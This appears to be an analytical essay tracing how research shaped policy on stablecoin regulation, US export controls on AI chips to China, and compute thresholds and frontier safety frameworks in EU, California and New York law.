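The history is less settled than the word "wildcat" implies. According to AIER, a free-market research institute, the name referred to banks in Michigan that opened "where the wildcats roamed". Michigan began a system of lightly regulated "free banking" in 1837, and it was an extreme case. In the 1980s the economists Arthur Rolnick and Warren Weber studied free banks in four other states and found that only about 15% had failed to redeem all their notes at face value. They attributed these failures mostly to falling prices of the state bonds that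 backed the notes, not to fraud. Gorton's own research in the 1990s found that people who traded the notes had priced their risks fairly well.

These findings weaken the part of the comparison that concerns fraud, but they barely affect the argument about runs. A bank whose bonds have lost value is in the same position as the issuer with $95. If people had to work out what each note was worth, the notes were inconvenient as money even when people priced them correctly. A better objection is that anyone can check a stablecoin's price online at any moment, whereas a merchant in 1850 relied on printed lists of discounts and might be hundreds of miles from the bank. That makes stablecoins easier to use than the old notes, though it also allows much faster runs.

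### The 2021 report

On 1 November 2021 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which the Treasury secretary chairs, and two bank regulators published the *Interagency Report on Stablecoins*. The largest stablecoins were worth more than $127 billion by that October, up 500% in a year, according to *Unstable*, by the law firm White & Case.

The report explained runs much as Gorton and Zhang did. It described a "self-reinforcing cycle of redemptions and fire sales" that could spread to other stablecoins and financial companies. It recommended that Congress let only insured banks issue stablecoins, put companies that store customers' tokens under federal oversight, and limit ties between issuers and commercial companies. It did not recommend a digital dollar.

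Gorton was one of the experts whom officials consulted, but the report would probably have reached similar conclusions without "Taming Wildcat Stablecoins". The day before the paper came out, Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary, had announced that the working group would meet to discuss stablecoins. In December 2020, three members of Congress had proposed requiring stablecoin issuers to have bank charters. Lael Brainard, a Federal Reserve governor, had cited the notorious private banknotes of the nineteenth century in a May 2021 speech. Officials also consulted several other scholars of money and banking, including Morgan Ricks and Dan Awrey.

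The explanation of runs was even older, dating from the standard model of bank runs that Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. Because Zhang worked at the Federal Reserve, it is also hard to tell whether the paper influenced people there or partly reflected what they already thought. The paper's main contribution was probably a memorable comparison that helped people see a new technology as a familiar kind of bank.

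### What Congress kept

The GENIUS Act became law on 18 July 2025. Anyone who knowingly issues a payment stablecoin in the United States without permission can face a fine of up to $1 million and five years in prison. The table compares the Act's main clauses with the 2021 report.

| Subject | What the 2021 report found or proposed | GENIUS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers | Only insured banks | Subsidiaries of insured banks, and non-banks with federal or state approval |
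| Reserves | No standards, and some issuers reportedly held risky assets | At least one dollar per token in cash, bank deposits, short-term Treasury securities or similar assets |
| Redemption | Some issuers could delay or suspend it | Issuers must publish clear procedures, and only regulators can impose discretionary limits |
| Disclosure | Inconsistent | Monthly reports, which accountants examine and executives certify |
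| Failure of an issuer | Deposit insurance and special procedures for failed banks | No federal insurance, but holders have priority over other creditors |
| Companies that store tokens | Federal oversight | Federal or state oversight, and rules on separating customers' assets |
| Commercial companies | Limits on ties with issuers | Public companies outside finance need unanimous approval from three officials |

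Congress accepted most of the 2021 report's explanation of why stablecoin holders might lose confidence. The law's clauses on reserves, redemption and disclosure all address reasons the report gave. For example, Treasury securities held as reserves must mature within 93 days, and securities that mature so soon rarely lose much value.

But Congress rejected the report's main remedy, which was to let only insured banks issue stablecoins. Under the law, insured banks have to set up subsidiaries to issue payment stablecoins. Issuers can choose state regulation until they have issued $10 billion, according to a summary by IFEBP, an association for people who manage employee benefits. Regulators must set capital requirements, but these cannot exceed what is sufficient to keep an issuer operating.

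The reserve clause is closest to Gorton and Zhang's mildest option, but it is looser than they described because it also lets issuers hold deposits at ordinary banks, shares in money market funds and certain overnight loans. Congress did not create a digital dollar, and President Trump had already ordered federal agencies in January 2025 to stop working on one.

### Why the remedy changed

A diagnosis is easier to accept than a remedy because it leaves officials more than one way to act. Someone who believes that stablecoins can suffer runs might want deposit insurance, safer reserves or a public alternative, which would cost issuers very different amounts. White & Case pointed out that the 2021 report's proposal would force every large issuer to become an insured bank or accept similar regulation. Reserve rules were much cheaper, especially for companies that already held mostly cash and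 Treasury securities, and a federal licence would make their tokens more respectable. Issuers therefore had good reason to accept that runs were a risk but fight the report's proposal, much as the cable and telephone companies fought open access.

The alternative was ready well before Congress acted. In April 2022 Senator Pat Toomey, a Republican, published a draft bill that would have allowed non-banks to issue stablecoins. That June New York's financial regulator told the issuers it supervised to back every token, redeem tokens promptly and have accountants check the reserves each month. It allowed Treasury bills in the reserves only if they were within three months of maturity. The clauses of the GENIUS Act resemble the New York guidance more closely than they resemble "Taming Wildcat Stablecoins", so the guidance is the likelier model. In July 2023 a House committee approved a bill that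 also allowed non-bank issuers, but the full House never voted on it.

TerraUSD, a stablecoin worth about $18 billion, collapsed in May 2022. It had no ordinary reserve of dollars. Holders could instead exchange each token for a dollar's worth of Luna, another token from the same developers. When they rushed to do so, Luna became almost worthless. The collapse made runs much easier to explain to legislators. *We Must Protect Investors and Our Banking System From the Crypto Industry* (Wilmarth, 2023) treated the wider crash as proof that stablecoins are vulnerable whenever people seriously doubt their reserves.

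The collapse of TerraUSD cannot explain why Congress chose reserve rules over bank charters, because it supported both. It also had surprisingly little effect on the scope of the law. The GENIUS Act defines a payment stablecoin as one that the issuer must redeem for national currency or a bank deposit. A token like TerraUSD, which was redeemable only for Luna, would probably fall outside that definition. The 2021 report had also excluded such tokens, because they were less widely used.

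Campaign money and the 2024 election better explain why a bill finally passed. Fairshake, a campaign group funded mainly by cryptocurrency companies and investors, spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was sceptical of the industry. Brown lost, but Republicans won 53 Senate seats, so they would have taken over the committee even if he had kept his. The money may have had more effect on legislators who saw Brown lose and did not want to be targeted next. The Senate passed the GENIUS Act by 68 votes to 30, with the support of 18 Democrats, and the House passed it by 308 to 122.

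The House committee had already approved a bill with a similar basic design in 2023, so the design did not come from the money or the election. But Trump had campaigned as a supporter of the industry, and his family had a stake in a company with its own stablecoin. A Democratic president and Senate might have passed a law with tighter limits on non-banks, or no law at all.

Research friendly to the industry may have influenced some of the exemptions. Coin Center, a Washington research and advocacy group, had argued for years that the law should not treat people who write cryptocurrency software as financial companies. The 2021 working group also consulted it. The GENIUS Act excludes software developers and people who validate transactions from its definition of a "digital asset service provider", and it exempts direct transfers between individuals. These exemptions closely match Coin Center's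 position, but many companies wanted them too, so the similarity does not show who persuaded Congress.

Gorton and Zhang's influence on the law was therefore conceptual at most. They helped spread an explanation that many officials already accepted, and Congress would very likely have written reserve rules without them. The success of a diagnosis can also mean less than it seems, because legislators who want to please an industry can agree that a danger exists and cite the researchers' concerns, but still choose the remedy the industry prefers.

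### Are safe reserves enough?

Gorton and Zhang do not regard the law as a success. In *May a Thousand Stablecoins Bloom* (2025), they predicted that the growth of stablecoins would probably lead to a financial crisis and again called for a digital dollar. Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, used the same history to praise the law, comparing it in *OCC Finalizes Rule to Implement GENIUS Act on Payment Stablecoins* (2026) to the National Currency Act of 1863, which set up a national system for banknotes.

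The comparison is partly fair, because banks had to back the new national notes with Treasury securities. But Gorton and Zhang wrote that "this is where the similarities end". Congress wanted the national notes to replace other private money, and it soon put a 10% tax on payments that banks made in rival notes. The Treasury also guaranteed the national notes if the issuing bank failed, but stablecoin holders have no such guarantee.

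An episode in March 2023 supports both sides. Circle, the issuer of the second-largest stablecoin, held mostly safe assets, but $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion reserve was at Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed. The safe assets limited the possible loss to about 8% of the reserve, far less than TerraUSD holders lost. Yet holders of Circle's token still panicked, and its price fell below 90 cents and recovered only after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits. The GENIUS Act allows bank deposits in reserves, although regulators can limit how much an issuer keeps at any one bank.

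Giving holders priority in bankruptcy may not prevent a run either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation*, a court can temporarily halt claims against a failed issuer, so a holder who needs the money this week might redeem at the first sign of trouble, even if the issuer would eventually pay in full. Backing stablecoins with short-term Treasury securities makes a run less likely and less costly, but Gorton and Zhang are right that it does not remove the reason to run.

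### The rules in 2026

The law will take effect on 18 January 2027, and regulators have spent much of the time since it passed writing detailed rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and will license many non-bank issuers, had joined the recommendation in 2021 that only insured banks should issue stablecoins. It proposed its main rule under the law in February 2026 and finished it on 21 October. The rule covers reserves, redemption, capital and supervision, but leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule. The Federal Reserve did not propose its own rules until late September (Campbell 2026, *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*). Exchanges can keep selling some stablecoins from unlicensed issuers until July 2028.

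Banks and cryptocurrency companies have argued most about whether stablecoin holders should earn interest. The 2021 report warned that if people moved their savings from banks into stablecoins, banks might have less to lend and borrowing could become more expensive. The GENIUS Act bans issuers from paying interest to holders, which makes stablecoins less attractive for savings. But an exchange can still pay its customers "rewards" for holding stablecoins. Senator John Hickenlooper filed an amendment to extend the ban to companies affiliated with issuers, but it did not become part of the law.

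Davis-Diver's *Crypto Industry Gets Its Way on GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (June 2026) described an unlikely alliance of bankers and progressive legislators who thought the rules were too weak. The OCC had proposed limits on rewards from cryptocurrency platforms but left them out of the final rule (EconoTimes, *OCC Rule Drops Proposed Limits on Stablecoin Rewards, Drawing ABA Criticism*, 2026). Exchanges can therefore keep offering rewards that give customers a reason to move money from insured bank accounts into uninsured tokens.

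## Export controls on AI chips, 2019 to 2026

Congress accepted Gorton and Zhang's diagnosis but chose a different remedy. Researchers who studied the supply of AI chips had more control over policy, because several of them joined the White House in 2021 and helped write it. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. The limits on machines were close to what the researchers had published, but those on chips went much further than they had advised.

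### Few fabs and fewer machines

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips and pay other companies to make them in factories called fabs. In early 2021, only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States ran the most advanced fabs. Fabs use lithography machines to print circuits on silicon with light. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The next best, immersion machines, came from ASML and Nikon of Japan.

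Saif Khan, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), saw an opportunity for export controls. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, December 2019) identified lithography as a key constraint on China. Khan and Flynn (2020) estimated that China produced about 2% of the world's chipmaking equipment, too little to replace any machines the United States and its allies refused to sell.

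Unlike encryption software, a lithography machine fills a room, is easy to damage and usually needs its maker's help to install.

### What the researchers proposed

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) set out the fullest version of the plan. It proposed that the United States and its allies stop selling China the machines for advanced chip factories, so that China would have to keep importing advanced chips. These countries could then refuse to sell those chips to the Chinese military or to agencies that violate human rights, while still selling them to ordinary businesses.

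The order of these steps mattered. CSET's earlier *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* called AI chips "not yet a promising target" because China would probably invest in making its own if the United States blocked chips before it blocked chipmaking machines.

Officials also had to decide which machines to block. The industry labels each generation of chips in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer chips. Khan compared four possible limits.

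| Block machines for chips at | Cost of using older chips instead, compared with 5 nm | China's existing capacity in this range | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | Significant | Moderate in the near term |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | Small | Strong, at least in the near term |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | Minimal | Strong in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm and below | Less than twice | None | Long-lasting, but perhaps too small |

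A limit of 45 nm would have forced China to rely on the most expensive substitutes, but China already had many fabs at that level and was learning to make the machines for them. Khan thought a limit of 28 or 16 nm would work for longer.

Khan also wanted officials to refuse licences by default for sales to Chinese fabs, because case-by-case reviews usually ended in approval. The allies would have to act together, or American companies would lose customers to foreign rivals. Khan warned that a broad ban on selling chips to China "could severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry". For AI chips, he proposed that sellers report their sales and that governments restrict only users who developed AI unsafely, unethically or for military purposes.

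In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, published its final report. It recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands deny export licenses to China by default for machines that can make chips at 16 nm and below (van Gerven, *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*). The aim was to keep China two generations behind, according to Fortune (2021). CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, was also a commissioner, so the commission's agreement with CSET is weaker support for the plan than it looks.

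### From the think tank to the White House

Unlike Carter, the chip researchers entered government before the decision. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, names five who had joined the Biden administration by the end of 2021.

| Person | Earlier work | Government post |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director of CSET and member of the commission | Senior technology posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office, March 2021 to June 2022 |
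| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow at CSET | Senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, from 2021 |
| Ben Buchanan | Senior fellow at CSET | Director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, later the White House special adviser on AI |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow at CSET | White House technology staff, from 2021 |
| Chris McGuire | Led research at the commission | White House technology staff, from 2021 |

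Buchanan and his colleagues still needed almost two years. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he says they had worked out the theory in 2019 and 2020. He recalls someone in a meeting telling him, "you've worked out the theory, but what we're doing here is practice", and says they had to learn how to get several departments to agree.

Former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra did much of this work, with support from Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Alan Estevez took over export controls at the Commerce Department in the spring of 2022. Chhabra and Matheny told him over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help, according to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*.

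President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. That August China held large military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited the island. One former official said the exercises made it clear that the government had to act quickly. They may have affected the timing of the controls, but they could not have prompted the plan, which already existed.

### The advice and the rule

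The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the details in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) and in its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

| Subject | Researchers' advice, 2021 | Rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for Chinese-owned fabs | Presume denial, with 16 nm as one possible limit | Presume denial if the fab makes logic chips (which perform calculations) at 16 or 14 nm and below |
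| Foreign-owned fabs in China | Exempt them under conditions | Decide case by case |
| AI chips | Monitor sales and block dangerous users | Presume denial for most sales to China |
| Chips made abroad with American tools | Control them sparingly, when allies will not cooperate | Control advanced chips bound for China |
| Allies | Act together | The United States acted first |
| Foreign employees of American companies | Control their access to technology lightly | No new licence for AI chip technology |
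| Renting chips through the cloud | Vet large customers | Not covered |

The rule on Chinese-owned fabs is a clear case of instrumental use. The 16-nanometer threshold alone would be weak evidence that research shaped the rule, because manufacturers change the structure of their transistors at about that size, making it an obvious cutoff. But Khan helped design the controls, so there is little doubt about how the idea reached the government.

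Khan had wanted to keep selling AI chips to civilian customers in China, but under the rule the government refused most sales to the whole country. The bureau's explanation of another part of the rule suggests a reason. It argued that American companies could not easily tell who would use their products for weapons, because China deliberately combines civilian and military research. A rule that blocked only dangerous users would have had the same problem. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that his view was "always maximalist". The papers' influence on the chip ban was therefore mostly conceptual. Officials had learned from them to treat computing power as the thing to control, and the same people then chose a harsher remedy in office.

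The government also ignored the advice to wait for allies, partly because Chinese companies were buying as many machines as they could before any controls began. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, the government also wanted to show the Netherlands and Japan that it would bear costs itself. Khan had suggested that American controls would put "skin in the game" and encourage the Dutch and Japanese to cooperate, and that October Estevez used the same phrase to defend the rule. The reasoning is the same, but the phrase is too common to prove that Khan influenced him. By the end of January 2023, the two allies had agreed to adopt their own controls, though these were looser than Washington wanted.

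### Would Washington have done it anyway?

The United States would very likely have tightened controls on chipmaking without CSET. In 2019 the first Trump administration required companies to get a licence before selling American technology to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Suppliers replied that goods made outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 officials turned to the foreign direct product rule, which lets the government control goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC used American machines, so it needed permission to make chips for Huawei. The administration also restricted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its best chipmaking machines to China.

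The researchers acknowledge the Trump administration's influence. McGuire told The Wire China that it had shown that "we had the regulatory tools", and in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra describes its action against the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE as the first move. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026) likewise finds that Biden's officials built on earlier efforts and made them more systematic. Both parties in Congress welcomed the 2022 rule, and Republicans wanted it to go further.

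The ban on AI chips is harder to explain without this group. The rule came out less than two months before ChatGPT, when few senior officials were thinking about AI. Government analysts might have proposed a ban themselves, but Buchanan, who is not a neutral witness, described official understanding of new technologies as "nascent" even after four years of improvement. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a different think tank, also judged CSET and the commission the two most influential outside institutions on these policies. Without them, the US government would probably have kept blacklisting Chinese companies and blocked more machines before restricting AI chip sales to all of China a year or more later.

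It is hard to say how much of this was due to CSET and how much to the people it hired. Chhabra had already worked at the Pentagon and on President Obama's National Security Council (ICAS's *Tarun Chhabra*), and Matheny had run a research agency for the intelligence services. Both might well have joined the Biden White House from another job. CSET at least gave them time to develop a plan and colleagues they could recruit.

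One of those appointments later drew criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny brought in Buchanan under a law that lets the government borrow staff from outside institutions. Critics saw a conflict of interest because both men had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, an AI company that supported policies they worked on. Anthropic did not exist when CSET published its first chip reports, so it cannot have inspired them. The critics' concern about independence is stronger, because researchers who become officials judge their own proposals, and people who disagree with them may never get a hearing.

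### Revisions and reversals

Nvidia quickly designed two slightly weaker chips, the A800 and H800, that it could still sell to China. According to Allen (2025), the bureau later found that they offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 it banned them too, using a measure that included performance density, roughly a chip's computing power for its size. Buchanan wishes the government had used that measure from the start.

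In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have controlled sales of AI chips worldwide. Officials feared that China was getting chips through other countries. Nvidia attacked the rule as a "regulatory morass", and the second Trump administration withdrew it in May, arguing that it would hurt legitimate sales.

President Trump kept the older controls but was willing to negotiate over them. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. It reversed that decision in July (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), and in August it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is more capable than the H100, a chip officials had blocked in 2022. Allowing these sales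 largely abandoned the idea of refusing China advanced AI chips.

Influence through staff was also easily lost. The controls remained, but by September 2025 Trump had closed the National Security Council directorate that had done much to design them, and the bureau had lost at least 30% of its export policy and licensing staff, according to The Wire China.

The bureau then tightened policy again. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that companies needed a licence to sell advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). On 16 November it announced a much broader rule, effective three days later, to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely through data centres in other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high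 risk of diversion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

Khan had warned in January 2021 that renting computing power would give China a "backdoor". The new rule differs from his proposal, since he wanted cloud companies to vet large customers and the rule puts duties on data centres and chip exporters. A scandal seems to have prompted it. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his ties to an associate at Megaspeed, a data centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). This fits Kingdon's model well, because the problem and a remedy had been known for almost six years when the scandal opened a policy window.

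### Do the controls work?

Influential research can still lead to bad policy, so whether the controls worked is a separate question. Supporters point to how few advanced chips China makes. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said China could make about 200,000 that year, far below domestic demand. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) credits the controls with keeping EUV machines out of China and leaving its AI companies short of computing power. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) also argues that because chips are scarce everywhere, each one that goes to China is one fewer for American and allied users.

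Critics reply that the controls cost American companies money and gave Chinese ones a protected market. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the H20 restrictions alone, and ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argues that lost revenue leaves American companies less to spend on research. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026). CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* says that Chinese fabs are replacing American machines because they no longer trust American suppliers.

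These figures are compatible. Huawei can sell every chip it makes to customers who cannot buy enough from Nvidia, and still make too few to meet demand. China also wanted to be self-sufficient before the controls began. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites Chinese targets from 2015, including domestic production of EUV machines. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to invest in these goals, but also made the goals harder to achieve.

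The critics' best argument resembles CSET's early warning that China would build more fabs if the United States cut off chips but not chipmaking machines. The government restricted both in 2022, but left large gaps in the controls on machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that the countrywide controls blocked only the most advanced equipment, and that toolmakers kept selling China vast quantities of other capable machines. In 2021, Khan urged the Dutch and Japanese to block exports of immersion lithography machines, but AEI reports that Chinese chipmakers are still acquiring them.

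## Compute thresholds and safety frameworks in AI law, 2022 to 2026

Governments use export controls on chips to keep computing power from rivals. Since 2023 they have also used computing power to decide which AI developers must follow special safety rules. Researchers proposed the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. They also proposed the main duty, a frontier safety framework, in which a developer publicly commits to test its strongest models for dangerous abilities and act on the results. The EU, California and New York have put both ideas into law, but legislators softened or dropped the most demanding part of the framework, a promise to stop when safeguards fall behind those abilities.

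### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a sense of scale: one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. For a language model, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the work done for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each.

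Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations, which would use about 190,000 A100 chips for a week. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and the usual American one is 10²⁶, so this model would fall under the European rules but not the American ones. The developer could do this calculation before training began, which is a large part of why legislators like the measure.

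### From an example to a law

By 2022, researchers had published estimates of the compute used to train many well-known AI systems. It had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and only a few rich companies could afford the largest training runs. A rule based on compute could therefore cover those companies and exempt everyone else.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) turned this into a proposal that July. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper called for safety standards, reports to the government and enforcement, possibly including licences. An appendix gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold and estimated that the computing alone would cost about $100 million or more. The paper stressed that it was making no definite recommendation. It also warned that better algorithms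 would let developers build equally capable models with less compute, and suggested a formula that would lower the threshold over time.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the same number, requiring developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected its weights (the trained parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things.

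The match suggests influence but does not prove it. 10²⁶ is a round number slightly above the computing power used to train the largest models of the time, so an official who wanted to exempt everything already on sale might have chosen it independently. White House staff who had worked on the chip controls were also used to thinking about AI in terms of computing power. Researchers probably gave officials the idea of a threshold, but it is less certain that this paper gave them the number. Without that research, officials might have used a measure they already knew, such as the number of users, which the EU uses to identify very large online platforms.

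The order adopted the paper's reporting proposals but not its licensing proposals. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) reported that no model in use had crossed the order's threshold as of July 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York later wrote the same threshold, 10²⁶, into their own laws.

The EU AI Act, which has lasted longer, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the example in "Frontier AI Regulation", so the number probably didn't come from that paper.

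### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, is listed as a contributor to "Frontier AI Regulation". A year later she argued that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She said that governments had not justified either number and that small models kept overtaking much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having less than 5% as many parameters. She also argued that the laws were vague about how to count compute, which made the thresholds easy to evade. Hooker proposed a threshold that would change each year according to the models released, and an index that combined compute with other measures of risk.

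Heim and Koessler accepted much of the criticism. Compute predicts how well a model fits its data, which predicts its abilities, which predict the risk, and each prediction is imprecise. But they thought Hooker had misunderstood the purpose of a threshold. It should be a first filter that selects models for closer examination, and the results of that examination should determine which safeguards a developer needs. A better measure, such as a test of dangerous abilities, can't serve as the first filter because nobody can run it until the model exists.

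This reply is convincing about models that the threshold catches unnecessarily, since an extra report is a small burden for a large developer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the same point about registration. The reply is less convincing about dangerous models below the threshold, because they never get the closer examination. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, yet the model competed with leading American models of that year.

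Newer training methods have made the problem worse. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the long first run on a large dataset, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. Developers now also make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the results. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes 25 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them, this adds 8 × 10²⁵ operations, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to write and six to learn from. The total would then be about 1.2 × 10²⁶, above the American threshold, but a count of pre-training alone would still be 3.6 × 10²⁵.

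Legislators defined training compute better than the researchers did. The EU AI Act's explanatory text includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the total, and California's law includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

No method of counting training compute accounts for what happens after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computation on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, and that if the threshold included this computation, whether a model crossed it would depend on how each customer used it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can also get similar abilities with much less compute by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation.

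A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicted that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. California and New York reduce this problem by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts small companies from most of the rules, even if they develop a dangerous model.

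### The idea of a conditional pause

METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In September 2023, its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* proposed that each AI developer state in advance which abilities its current protections could handle and when it would be too dangerous to continue.

Suppose tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company would have to keep users from getting that help and thieves from stealing the model. If it could not prevent misuse, it would not release the model, even to its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would secure the model as well as possible and stop developing similar models until its security improved. METR hoped this approach would appeal both to people who wanted a halt to AI development and to people who thought the danger was exaggerated, because a company would stop only if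 tests showed the danger.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September, a week before METR's article, so the article cannot have caused it. But METR had already been discussing the idea with several organisations. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a later statement for the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy.

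At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not.

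The EU then wrote a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The table compares the code and the California law with METR's five components.

| | METR, 2023 | EU code, 2025 | California's SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Name the abilities that current protections cannot handle | Define levels of risk and which are acceptable | Describe the limits the company uses |
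| Protections | State what is needed to contain the danger | Apply protections until the risk is acceptable | Describe the protections |
| Evaluation | Test for early warning signs | Test, usually with outside evaluators | Describe the tests and any use of outsiders |
| Response | Pause if protections fall behind | Continue only if the company finds the risk acceptable | No duty to pause |
| Accountability | Let outsiders check and criticise | Report to the EU's AI Office | Publish the framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers |

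The provisions in the first three rows of the table follow METR closely, so they are examples of instrumental use. METR's requirement to pause carried over less fully. The EU code keeps a version of it but lets each company decide what risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million, but the framework need not include a promise to pause.

### How California and New York weakened their bills

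California had considered a stronger law in 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued, much as Hooker had, that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that a law about the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold, so the threshold was probably not his main reason for the veto.

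After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would design their own safeguards but have to disclose enough for others to check them. Three weeks later, Wiener expanded SB 53 from a much smaller bill into a transparency measure. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), said the new provisions drew on the group's recommendations.

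The timing and content both support this claim. But Wiener had wanted to regulate these companies since at least 2024 and did not need persuading. The report mainly showed what Governor Newsom might sign, and made it awkward for him to veto a bill based on advice he had requested. Without it, Wiener would probably have tried again with a bill that Newsom was less likely to accept.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, also traces SB 53's approach back to the expert group and says that it inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The report is not a neutral source, because its co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert group. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic.

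Lobbyists weakened SB 53 further before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Late amendments also reduced the number of employees who could claim whistleblower protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

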